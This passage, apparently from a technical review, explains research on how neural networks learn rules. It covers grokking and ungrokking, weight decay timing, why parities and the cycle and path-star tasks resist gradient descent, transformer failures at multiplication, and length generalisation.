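The efficiency account predicts that a network that has learned the rule will go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs and then on small subsets. Networks stayed accurate on all pairs when the subset was above a certain size, but with smaller subsets, accuracy on the pairs outside the subset fell almost to zero. This threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay, as the account also predicts.

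The researchers call this ungrokking. The rule still gave the right answer for every example in the smaller dataset. The networks lost it only because storing a few answers had become more efficient than using the rule.

Near the critical size, the two solutions should be almost equally strong. The researchers ran 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six generalised partially, and one of these got 83% of the test pairs right. This result is consistent with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory also allowed for training to settle on one solution or the other.

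### Other explanations of the delay

The efficiency account does not explain why networks learn the general rule more slowly than they memorise answers. It also depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it.

Theories of "lazy" and "rich" training address the first gap. In lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values, so the network's hidden features hardly change and it behaves like a kernel method. It can fit the training pairs but generalises poorly if the task needs new features, such as the angles in modular addition. In rich training, the features change. On this view, grokking is a late transition from lazy to rich training. Song and Ye cite two 2024 studies that support it. Kumar and colleagues showed that the scale of the network's outputs and a poor match between its initial features and the task can both delay feature learning. Lyu and colleagues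 showed mathematically that large starting weights combined with weak weight decay produce grokking in specific models.

Experiments also support a role for the starting weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, researchers can produce or prevent grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights, and grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues accept that large starting weights can slow the learning of a rule, but they expect some other cause in tasks like modular addition. The two accounts are compatible, because lazy training may explain why a network learns the rule late, while efficiency may explain why it keeps the rule once learned.

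Numerical effects may help to explain grokking without weight decay. Thilak and colleagues (2022) linked it to "slingshots", bursts of instability that some optimisers produce late in training. These bursts may act as hidden regularisation. But most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without them, so slingshots cannot be the general cause. Rounding can also matter, because when a network is very confident, the computer may round the loss on an example to exactly zero, which removes part of the training signal. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself slightly favours efficient solutions, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

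### Which network sizes grok

Song and Ye treated grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all possible modular division examples, with ten random starts for each setting. For each size, they measured a generalisation time and a memorisation time. The generalisation time is the number of passes through the data the network needs to get 99% of the held-out examples right. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit 99% of the labels in an equally large dataset with random labels.

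The time to memorise the answers and the time to learn the rule both get shorter as networks grow, but at first the memorisation time falls much faster. A small network therefore learns the rule before it could have memorised the answers, while a larger one memorises first and generalises after a delay, which is called grokking. For division modulo 113, the formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their data give about 880 passes to memorise and 170 to generalise for a network with 150,000 weights. With 500,000 weights, they give 16 passes to memorise and 45 to generalise.

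The smaller of these networks could store nearly three times as much information as the training labels contain, but it generalises first because memorising would take longer.

Song and Ye predicted that grokking begins at the network size where memorising and generalising take equal time. Across ten prime moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the predictions were consistently too high, typically by about 48%. The error also changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating whenever they change. Part of the problem may be that the generalisation time is measured on networks that may also be memorising, which could slow them down.

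The fitted formulas also predicted that for larger datasets, those with a modulus above about 168, no network size would grok in all ten runs, because memorising would always take longer than learning the rule. Song and Ye found no such size at 193, 197 or 199, but found five cases at 173, 181 and 191. The general trend was as predicted, but the predicted boundary was too low. Its uncertainty range, 149 to 193, covers all five cases.

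### When more data makes learning slower

In the cost model, more data always favours the rule, but it doesn't necessarily make the network learn the rule sooner. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) reports a task where learning was fastest with a medium-sized dataset.

The task is based on the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. The network receives two strings of five letters and has to fill in a six-by-six grid of numbers. The first row and column are fixed. Every other cell is the largest of three values: the cell above minus 5, the cell to the left minus 5, and the diagonal neighbour plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they differ. An answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

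So and colleagues trained small transformers on between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings. They counted how many weight updates each network needed to get 98% of new grids right, up to a limit of 50,000 updates. The number was lowest for intermediate dataset sizes and rose again for the largest. They found no such rise for three-digit multiplication over the range they tested.

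The result depends on measuring training time in updates. Each update uses 160 examples, so 50,000 updates amount to 8,000 passes through a dataset of 1,000 pairs but only 80 passes through one of 100,000. Measured in passes, larger datasets were still faster. The averages also leave out runs that never reached the threshold. The study therefore concerns the best use of a fixed number of updates, and is not evidence that more data leads to a worse final result.

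To see how much of the training was memorisation, the researchers added four random bits to the end of each grid. The bits were fixed for each pair of strings, but no rule could predict them, so the network had to memorise them. With small datasets, the network learned the grids and the random bits at about the same pace, and failed on new grids. With larger datasets, it learned the training grids much earlier than the random bits, even though each grid has 36 numbers and there were only four bits to memorise for each one.

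Early in training, accuracy on the training grids roughly equalled accuracy on new grids plus accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that a partly learned rule was already helping the network fit its training set, while memorisation accounted for the rest. It may also explain why, around the dataset size where networks began to generalise, adding examples made them fit the training set in fewer updates. However, the random bits are only a comparison and don't measure how many grids the network had memorised. The bits also took longer to memorise as the dataset grew, which may be one reason for the slowdown.

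So and colleagues found another possible reason using cellular automata like those in Gray's experiments. Their transformers received a row of 20 cells and had to predict the next eight rows under one of three rules. The table shows how much information about a cell's next state the best choice of one, two or three neighbouring cells provides, where 1 bit settles the answer. (A cell counts as one of its own neighbours here.)

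| Rule | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | Effect of more data on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0.094 bits | 0.750 bits | 1 bit | Faster, then level |
| Rule 90 (XOR of the two outer cells) | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Faster, then slower |
| Rule 150 (XOR of all three cells) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Rarely learned within the limit |

In Rule 110, a single cell weakly predicts the answer, so a network can start to improve before it has learned the whole rule. In Rule 90, no single cell helps predict the answer if all rows are equally likely. But in a small random sample, one of the outer cells may happen to match the answer slightly more than half the time. These chance correlations fade as the dataset grows. Rule 150, the XOR rule that many of Gray's networks learned, gives a network even less to start from, and longer parities are much harder still.

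Two experiments support the explanation. Networks trained on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which create such clues, learned Rule 90 in far fewer updates when the dataset was large, even though they were still tested on ordinary random rows. Networks also took longer on average to fit a dataset of 2,000 rows built without any single-cell clues in the first step than to fit a comparable random dataset. However, both changes also affected other properties of the rows, and nobody has yet measured whether similar clues exist in the alignment task.

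### When to apply weight decay

If weight decay works by removing stored answers, its timing during training may matter. Ali (2026) tested this in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, using a task with 16 symbols and eight fixed ways of reshuffling them. The network received a symbol and two reshuffles, and had to give the result of applying one after the other. It trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of reshuffles and was tested on the other 19. Every reshuffle in the test had appeared in training, but not in the same ordered pair.

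Each row of this table except the first applies the same total amount of weight decay over 20,000 training steps:

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Ali argues that very early weight decay shrinks the stored answers and the general rule in proportion, before the network has stored enough for decay to favour the rule. Later, weight decay mainly removes stored answers, leaving errors for the rule to correct.

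This explanation does not fit all the results. Moving the start of the first window from step 0 to step 400 raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. The two windows share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps, so the difference is too large to explain if decay in the first 400 steps was merely wasted, without doing harm. Under the published update rule, a full window of decay would also shrink the weights by only about 6% on its own. Most settings had only three or four runs, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

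It may not apply to grokking in arithmetic either. Ali found that networks trained on modular arithmetic grokked five times faster with constant weight decay of a suitable strength than with weight decay applied only during a window of training.

### Combining stored facts

Some tasks require both stored facts and a rule for combining them. A model may store the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but be unable to output the year Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step. An ordinary transformer tends to look up facts in its early layers. By the time it has identified Michelle, the layers that could look up her year of birth have already run, and the later layers may not hold that fact.

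A transformer that reuses the same layers can avoid this problem because the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. In *Grokking of implicit reasoning in transformers* (2024), Wang and colleagues traced success on such questions to an internal circuit that first finds the intermediate entity (here, Michelle) and then looks up the second fact. Their results suggested that the circuit forms when training continues long after the network has fitted its training set.

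He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, question what the long training adds. They trained transformers with shared layers on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in training questions that combined facts. They then tested the networks on combined questions about those 2,000 facts.

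With ordinary training, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right intermediate entity in questions about the withheld facts, but its final answers became reliably correct only after a million steps. For facts that appeared in combined training questions, the network used the same path from early on. He and colleagues conclude that grokking gradually brings the remaining facts into this existing path rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

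To test this, they added training questions that combined each withheld fact with other facts, both as the first step and as the second. Within 300,000 steps, the network reached every correct test answer through the intermediate entity, as the grokked network had. So more varied training questions could replace most of the extra training. However, this test was easier because the withheld facts had now appeared in combined questions, though not in the ones used for testing. The result therefore doesn't show that a network can learn the same method as quickly from the original data.

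The findings agree with Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit and differ mainly on when it forms and what the later training does. He and colleagues also found that accuracy can rise late, in a curve that looks like grokking, without the model using the circuit. This happened when the added questions used the withheld facts only as the second step, and the correct answers did not go through the intermediate entity.

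The circuit was also less general than its test score suggested. The researchers taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. A network with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combined question. When the new fact was the second step, the network found the right intermediate entity but failed to answer, so it had not learned a fully general algorithm for combining facts. All these results come from transformers with shared layers, and He and colleagues do not expect them to carry over to ordinary transformers.

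### When memorisation wins

Memorisation is more efficient than learning the rule when the dataset is below the critical size, and for some tasks no dataset is large enough. In the earlier calculation, the rule became more efficient only above 2,000 examples. Addition modulo 44 has only 1,936 possible pairs, so if the same threshold applied, storing them all would be more efficient. Varma and colleagues note that this can happen in any task with few possible inputs.

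Making the rule harder to implement favours storage, just as reducing the data does. If A rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the critical size rises from 2,000 to 6,000, and a dataset of 4,000 examples that used to favour the rule now favours storage. How hard a rule is to implement depends on the network as well as the task. Combining facts is harder for an ordinary transformer, which may have to store the same fact in early and late layers, than for one that can reuse its layers.

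Regularisation has to be strong enough to favour the general rule over stored answers. In Ali's task, networks without weight decay failed on new combinations whatever the size of their starting weights. Too much constant decay also led to failure in most cases, probably because it suppresses the rule along with the stored answers. If the timing results hold up, even the right total amount of decay can fail when it is all applied at the start of training.

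A network may also memorise because training ends too early. Nanda and colleagues' network would have looked like a pure memoriser after 5,000 passes, although the rule was already developing inside it. The time a network takes to generalise grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks towards the critical size, which is why Varma and colleagues' estimate of that size was well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. Some of their runs near the critical size stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the runs that never did so would have improved with more time.

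## Rules that training fails to find

In modular addition, the network was gradually learning the general rule long before the test score rose. Gradient descent never starts to learn some other rules, even though they may be short and exact, the network may be large enough to represent them, and a few dozen examples may be enough to identify them.

### What a network can compute and what it can learn

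Suppose a panel has 30 switches and one lamp. Flipping a connected switch always toggles the lamp, and the other switches do nothing. If the lamp is off when all the switches are off, it is on exactly when an odd number of connected switches are on. Predicting whether the lamp is on therefore means computing the parity of some of the 30 bits, and the learner isn't told which ones.

A small network can represent this rule. Let k be the number of connected switches and s the number of those that are on. Write [z]₊ for a ReLU unit, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

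1 − 2s + 4[s − 1]₊ − 4[s − 2]₊ + 4[s − 3]₊ − … ± 4[s − (k − 1)]₊

is +1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd, because each new unit reverses the slope at the next whole number. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a construction of this kind with k + 1 hidden units, so 31 units are enough for the whole panel.

Identifying the rule doesn't take much data either. With three switches, three examples can be enough. If the lamp is on when only switch 1 is on, switch 1 is connected. If the lamp is also on when only switches 1 and 2 are on, switch 2 is not connected. If it is on when only switches 2 and 3 are on, switch 3 is connected. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, does the same for any number of switches. With 30 switches, 40 random examples are enough to identify the connected ones with a probability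 of about 99.9%.

So a network can represent the rule, and the data determine it. Whether gradient descent finds it is a separate question.

### Why the gradient contains so little information

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains the difficulty by comparing the gradients that different parities would produce. As before, each bit is +1 or −1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product. Multiplying two different parities cancels every bit they share and leaves the product of the bits that only one of them uses. On uniformly random inputs, this product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that correctly computes the parity of 29 of the 30 relevant bits therefore scores no better than guessing.

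Now let f(x) be the network's output, h(x) the right answer, and g(x) the rate at which f(x) changes as one particular weight increases. If the loss is ½(f(x) − h(x))², the slope of the average loss for that weight is

E[f(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]

The first term is the same for every target parity, so the learner can get information about the target only from the second term, the correlation between h and g.

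There are 2ᵈ parities of d bits, counting the empty one. When g is written as a weighted sum of parities, E[h(x)g(x)] is the coefficient of the parity h. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of all 2ᵈ coefficients add up to E[g(x)²]. The function g has only a fixed amount of correlation to share among all the possible targets. If each parity is equally likely to be the target, the average squared signal is

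E[g(x)²] / 2ᵈ

Adding this up over all the weights gives G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the sum of E[g(x)²] over the weights. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B random examples, which adds sampling noise of roughly G/√B. The table compares the two:

| Bits | Possible parities | Typical signal, as a share of G | Noise with 1,000 examples per step | Examples per step at which noise equals signal |
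|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 3.2% | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.003% | 3.2% | about 1.1 billion |

With 10 bits, the signal and noise are about equal, so the weights can move in the right direction over many steps. With 30 bits, the noise is about 1,000 times as large as the signal. A batch large enough to reduce the noise to the size of the signal would contain as many examples as there are 30-bit strings.

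The derivation holds for any network architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not help. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units did worse as the number of bits, d, grew. At around 30 bits, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The difficulty depends on how many bits are relevant. If that number is known, there are as many possible targets as ways to choose that many bits from the 30, which is 4,060 for three bits and about 155 million for 15. Parities of a few bits are therefore learnable even in long strings, but each further relevant bit, up to half the length of the string, weakens the signal.

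The argument applies only when training averages over many examples, because a single example still contains a full equation about the connected switches. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from specially designed starting weights, which make the network simulate a computer running Gaussian elimination. It also proves that gradient descent with a small amount of added noise can't learn parities in a reasonable number of steps. Nobody would use those starting weights in practice, but the result shows that the obstacle comes from the way people normally use gradient descent.

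### When the target is one known parity

If all 30 bits are relevant, there is only one possible target, and the bound of G² divided by 1 rules nothing out. The argument shows that no single method can learn most of a large class of parities. It does not show that any particular parity is hard, since a "learner" that always returns the full parity gets it right without training. Researchers still found that the full parity is hard for networks to learn in practice, so the explanation must involve the network and its starting weights.

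Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network's starting weights can determine whether it learns the full parity. A two-layer ReLU network with enough units can learn it quickly if every first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. They also prove that if the weights start from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a network trained by noisy gradient descent does no better than chance unless its size or training time grows exponentially.

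The reason is that the hidden layer contains what the network needs before any training, and only the output layer has to learn how to use it. Suppose all d weights of a hidden unit are +1 or −1, and let m be the number of positions where the input bit differs from the weight. The weighted sum is then d − 2m, and the parity of the input is the product of the weights times (−1)ᵐ, so the sum determines the parity. With Gaussian weights, the sum also depends on which positions differ, so it no longer counts them.

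Small changes to the initial weights can prevent this learning. The proof for ±1 weights still holds with added Gaussian noise up to about 1/d in size, and above some constant noise level the network provably fails. What happens between these levels is unknown. In experiments on 50-bit strings, networks with three hidden layers learned from ±1 weights and did worse as the noise grew. They failed when Abbe and colleagues chose each weight from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or set half the weights to zero.

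Shoshani and Shamir extended the negative result to every fixed parity above a minimum size, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights. They measured how strongly a threshold unit, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum is positive, correlates with the parity of k bits. Averaged over Gaussian weights, the squared correlation is below 6·exp(−k/4). For 100 bits, the typical correlation is less than 0.00001, whereas a unit that gives all 100 bits the same weight has a correlation of about 0.04. Almost all starting points are far from the useful regions of weight space, and the gradient at those points is so small that noisy gradient descent moves almost at random.

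The guarantee is useful only for large parities. Shoshani and Shamir prove that training fails with probability at least 1 − (T + 2)·exp(−k/18), minus a further term, where k is the number of bits in the parity and T is the number of steps. For 30 bits, this bound falls below zero after four steps and gives no guarantee. Both proofs of hardness for multi-unit networks also use a loss that rewards correlation with the right answer, because the usual losses are harder to analyse. The evidence that ordinary training fails at 30 or 50 bits is therefore experimental.

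### How much of the input a learner must combine

Parity's structure makes it convenient for proofs, but many other tasks share its main difficulty, which is that no small part of the input gives any hint of the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree, the smallest number of input positions that together give non-negligible information about the answer when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. "Non-negligible" means that, as the input gets longer, the information shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the input length.

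For the parity of the first k of n bits, where k is at most n/2, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 bits leave both answers equally likely. For the parity of all the bits, the token counts alone determine the answer. A transformer can easily average over its whole input, so the researchers expect that some ordinary transformers can learn the full parity.

They also designed a task about graphs, called the cycle task. In it, one-way roads join 2n towns, forming either one ring through all of them or two separate rings of n towns each. The input lists the roads in no useful order and names two towns, and the network has to determine whether a driver can get from one to the other. If there is one ring, the two towns are always n roads apart.

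Every town has one road in and one road out, so counting roads doesn't distinguish the two cases. Recognising a ring of n towns requires seeing all n of its roads, and any n − 1 roads look the same in both cases. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on this task, using 512 fresh examples at each step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million weights failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 steps. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" part for a version of the cycle task with one or three rings, under technical assumptions. Transformers with enough layers can represent the solution, so here too the difficulty is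 in finding it through training.

A less carefully built version of the task would have looked solvable, because a simple rule does well on it. On random graphs with 24 points and 24 directed edges, the rule scores around 82% by answering "not connected" whenever no edge leaves the start or no edge enters the destination. A transformer reached about 80% on the same graphs, and when it answered "not connected", one of those two conditions was almost always true. On graphs made of rings, where the rule is useless, the transformer answered "connected" every time and scored 50%.

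### The path-star task

Training examples can show every step of a solution without giving the network a useful signal for the one step that matters. An example is the path-star task, which researchers designed in 2024 to make next-token training fail. In a path-star graph, several separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a central root. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the endpoint of one path as the goal. The network has to write out the path from the root to the goal.

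Suppose there are five paths of four steps each. In next-token training, the network predicts each point while seeing the correct points before it. Only one edge leads onwards from each point after the root, so the network can predict the last three steps by looking up an edge each time, without using the goal. Training finds this cheat quickly because it works for every example.

Only the first step requires a choice, and the network can only guess, with a 20% chance of being right. To choose correctly, it would have to trace three edges back from the goal before writing its first point. Tracing back only one or two edges does not improve the guess, so training has no partial success to build on. The later steps might have taught the network to trace paths, but the cheat has already removed the loss on them.

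In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to store one large, fixed graph in their weights instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. Some training examples gave a point and asked for a neighbouring one, and together these covered every edge. Others gave a goal and asked for the whole path to it. The test used goals whose whole paths had not appeared in training.

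Transformers succeeded at this even on very large graphs, although they fail on small ones when the graph is given in the prompt. The same was true of Mamba, a different kind of sequence model. If the network stored each edge as a separate entry in a table, choosing the first step would require a long chain of lookups, and learning that chain should take time exponential in the length of the path. Instead, the networks had arranged their internal representations so that points closer together in the graph had more similar representations. A network can then pick the first step with a single comparison, to find which of the root's neighbours is closest to the goal.

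Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why training produces this arrangement rather than a table of edges, which would fit the training data equally well and can be just as compact. For large graphs, the training data also had to include every edge in both directions. The arrangement represents only the graph stored in the weights, so the network could not use it on a new graph given in a prompt.

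### Why small transformers fail at long multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had to write the eight-digit product without intermediate steps, starting with the last digit. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Two layers are enough to represent the method, though, because another two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed.

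Let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on. Digit cₖ of the product comes from adding all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k to the carry from the digit before. The last digit of this total is cₖ, and the rest is the next carry. Through the carries, every product with i + j below k can affect cₖ as well. The table shows how this relates to what ordinary training achieved:

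| Digit of the answer | Products added at this digit | Products that can affect it | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ (last) | 1 | 1 | Learned early |
| c₁ | 2 | 3 | Learned early |
| c₂ | 3 | 6 | Learned later |
| c₃ | 4 | 10 | Never learned |
| c₄ | 3 | 13 | Never learned |
| c₅ | 2 | 15 | Never learned |
| c₆ | 1 | 16 | Never learned |
| c₇ (first) | 0 | 16 | Learned early |

The first digit, c₇, is easier than its row suggests because the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine it. The loss on the middle digits stopped falling even though they were the only remaining source of error and the network still received gradients for them.

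In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attended to one pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the sequence. The second layer then collected the products needed. A simple linear formula could recover the running total for each digit fairly accurately from this network's internal activity, but not from the failed network's. In the failed network, changing an early digit of the input also had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer.

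To test this diagnosis, Bai and colleagues added a second training objective, predicting the running total at each digit. They report that the network then reached perfect accuracy without any written working in its training data. This is good evidence that the network had failed because it did not compute the running total. It does not show that gradient descent could never find the running total unaided, and the researchers mention earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights levelled off at 95% accuracy.

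In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently require a network to combine distant digits. Wei arranged all products of pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, which repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, then multiplied correctly in every test, including on numbers far longer than those in training.

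The comparison is imperfect because Wei's network never had to discover the intermediate steps from final answers, which is where the transformers of Bai and colleagues failed. The grid already contains every product of two digits, and Wei trained the network on the correct next state of the grid after each step. Wei's result shows that the difficulty depends on how the task is presented, and it fits the view that the transformers lacked a training signal about intermediate steps.

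### Memorising or staying at chance

A network that can't find the rule can still memorise its training data if it trains repeatedly on a fixed set. When it gets no signal about the parity, the answers are effectively random, like the labels that image classifiers fitted easily. In the 50-bit experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained some networks on a fixed dataset until the training loss was close to zero. Those with unsuitable starting weights still failed on new strings.

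Storing all 1,024 strings would solve the task for 10 bits, but there are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so a new random one will almost never match a stored one.

If every training step uses new examples, the network has nothing to memorise and may stay at chance throughout training. This happened in the 50-bit experiments and on the larger cycle tasks. A network that memorises gets a perfect training score, while one that stays at chance has learned nothing visible, but both fail because training did not find the rule.

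Many tasks also have easier parts, which the network learns. The transformers learned the outer digits of a product, the later steps of a path, and the number of roads at a town. Their average scores can look like partial understanding of the rule, although the rest may be as hard to learn as before.

### Changing which examples the network sees

The parity argument assumes uniformly random bits, and it weakens when the bits are biased. Suppose each bit is +1 with a probability of 95%, so its average is μ = 0.9. The covariance between one relevant bit and the parity of k bits is then

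μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²)

The covariance is zero for an irrelevant bit. With uniform bits, μ is 0, so if k is at least 2, the covariance is zero for relevant bits too, and no single bit helps predict the answer. With μ = 0.9, the covariance for a relevant bit is about 0.07 when there are 10 relevant bits and 0.009 when there are 30, which a network can detect from a realistic number of examples. In the lamp example, most switches are now off most of the time, so the learner often sees what one switch does alone. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that biased inputs make parities easier to learn. But the network also has to handle ordinary strings, which are rare in biased training data, so it makes sense to start with biased examples and move to uniform ones later.

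Easier examples of the same task can help in a similar way. In the cycle task with n = 7, the model with 10 million weights had learned nothing after 100,000 steps. When the researchers mixed in smaller rings, from n = 2 upwards, it did better than chance on n = 7 within 30,000 steps. It mastered the sizes in order of difficulty.

A curriculum that introduced each size only after the network reached 95% accuracy on the previous sizes led to high accuracy in slightly fewer steps than the mixture. Training on one size at a time took even fewer steps, but the network forgot the smaller sizes as it moved to larger ones.

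### Changing what the network writes

The order of the output matters because a network writes its answer one token at a time and can use what it has already written. In 4,998 + 5,001, the first digit of the answer is 9, but if the last digit of either number were one higher, the answer would be 10,000. A network that starts from the first digit has to work out every carry before it writes anything. If it starts from the last digit, each step needs only two digits and one carry. Likewise, a network that wrote the path in the path-star task from the goal back to the root would need to look up only one edge at each step.

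Writing the last digit first is not always enough, since the transformers that failed at four-digit multiplication already did so. Wei cites a study in which Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining reversed output with a deeper network, a curriculum and more balanced sampling. The figure doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

The most direct remedy is to supply the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with k small pictures, each of a line sloping up or down, where the answer was the parity of the k slopes. A network trained only on the final answer improved more slowly as k grew, and when k was large enough it did not improve at all in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received each line's slope as a label learned much faster, and the researchers trained them for only 2,500 steps.

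For parity, a scratchpad can list the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each entry is the product of the previous entry and one new bit, so the globality degree falls to 2. With 30 bits, the last entry depends on two of the 59 earlier tokens, which leaves 1,711 possible pairs. Without the scratchpad, a parity of 15 of the 30 bits could use any of about 155 million sets of bits. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers trained with such a scratchpad could learn the parity of the first 200 bits of a 400-bit string.

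A network can learn to carry out the steps internally, as in the multiplication study, where the training examples no longer included the working by the end. But whoever supplies the steps has to know them. Abbe and colleagues also considered scratchpads in which the network can write anything and receives feedback only on its final answer. They proved that this does not help on their version of the cycle task with one or three rings, and they conjecture that the same holds for other tasks with a high globality degree.

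Supplying the steps can also teach a narrower procedure than intended. On the cycle task, a scratchpad can follow the road from town to town until it reaches the destination or returns to the start. This reduces the globality degree to 3, and transformers learned the task easily. But a model trained on graphs of 24 towns where the scratchpad always took six steps failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12. It succeeded when the researchers changed the scratchpad so that the model could see only the original question and its latest step, which made every step look like the ones it had practised.

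## Inputs longer than those seen in training

Like the cycle-task model with its longer scratchpads, many networks do well at the lengths they were trained on but fail at longer ones. Length generalisation is the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.

Testing a network on inputs longer than any in its training data is a convenient way to check whether it has learned a general algorithm. The rule for parity or addition is the same at every length, and the network can't get the answers directly from stored training examples. Researchers can also generate as many long inputs as they like and compute the right answers.

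Testing a network on longer inputs doesn't always show whether it learned a general algorithm. A network may have learned the right procedure but fail because some part of it, such as its handling of positions, was never trained at the new length. A network may also succeed at eight times the training length but fail at eighty times.

Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion weights on 15-digit addition, and none could add 20-digit numbers (cited in Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*).

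### Where transformers go wrong

Most transformers use a positional encoding, a set of numbers that marks where each token stands. If a network learns a separate vector for each position and trains on 32 tokens, the vector for position 33 still has its random starting value. One remedy is to start short training inputs at random positions, so that later positions get some training. Another is to use a relative encoding, which encodes only the distance between tokens. No encoding works for every task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tried nine. Sinusoidal encodings, which represent positions as waves, generalised when the task was to look up an item by its number, and relative encodings worked for a lookup by content. Only networks without an encoding succeeded at tracking brackets nested to any depth.

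Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input grows. An attention head takes a weighted average over tokens, and a token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. If the one relevant token has a score of 6 and the other n − 1 tokens each have a score of 0, the relevant token gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + n − 1), which is 93% for 32 tokens, 61% for 256 and 9% for 4,096. A difference in scores that was large enough in training can therefore be too small for a longer input.

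The third difficulty is that a transformer has a fixed depth, or number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, while many tasks need one more step for each extra symbol. The standard model of such a task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. The automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them each time it reads a 1.

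A shallow network can still match an automaton at its training lengths without computing step by step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) studies constructions that do this. In one, the first layer works out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, the next layer combines pairs into fours, and so on. This takes five layers for 32 symbols and eight for 256.

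A constant number of layers is enough to simulate many automata. For parity, a network could count all the ones at once and then convert the count into "even" or "odd". But if it learns the conversion separately for each count, from strings of at most 32 bits, it won't have learned the answer for a count of 33. Such a network is exact on the training distribution but fails beyond it, so its solution is a shortcut with respect to length.

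### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language for predicting which tasks transformers can learn for all lengths. A program computes values at every position of the input. It can check which symbol stands at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums of counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. The value at the last position is the answer. This program checks whether at least half of the bits are ones:

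- ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1
- zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0
- majority(i) = [ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)]

For the string 10110, the values of ones(i) are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the values of zeros(i) are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The last comparison is 3 ≥ 2, so the answer is yes. A transformer can implement each count with an attention head that gives all positions so far the same weight. The head outputs a fraction instead of a count, but both fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result. The program does not depend on the length of the input.

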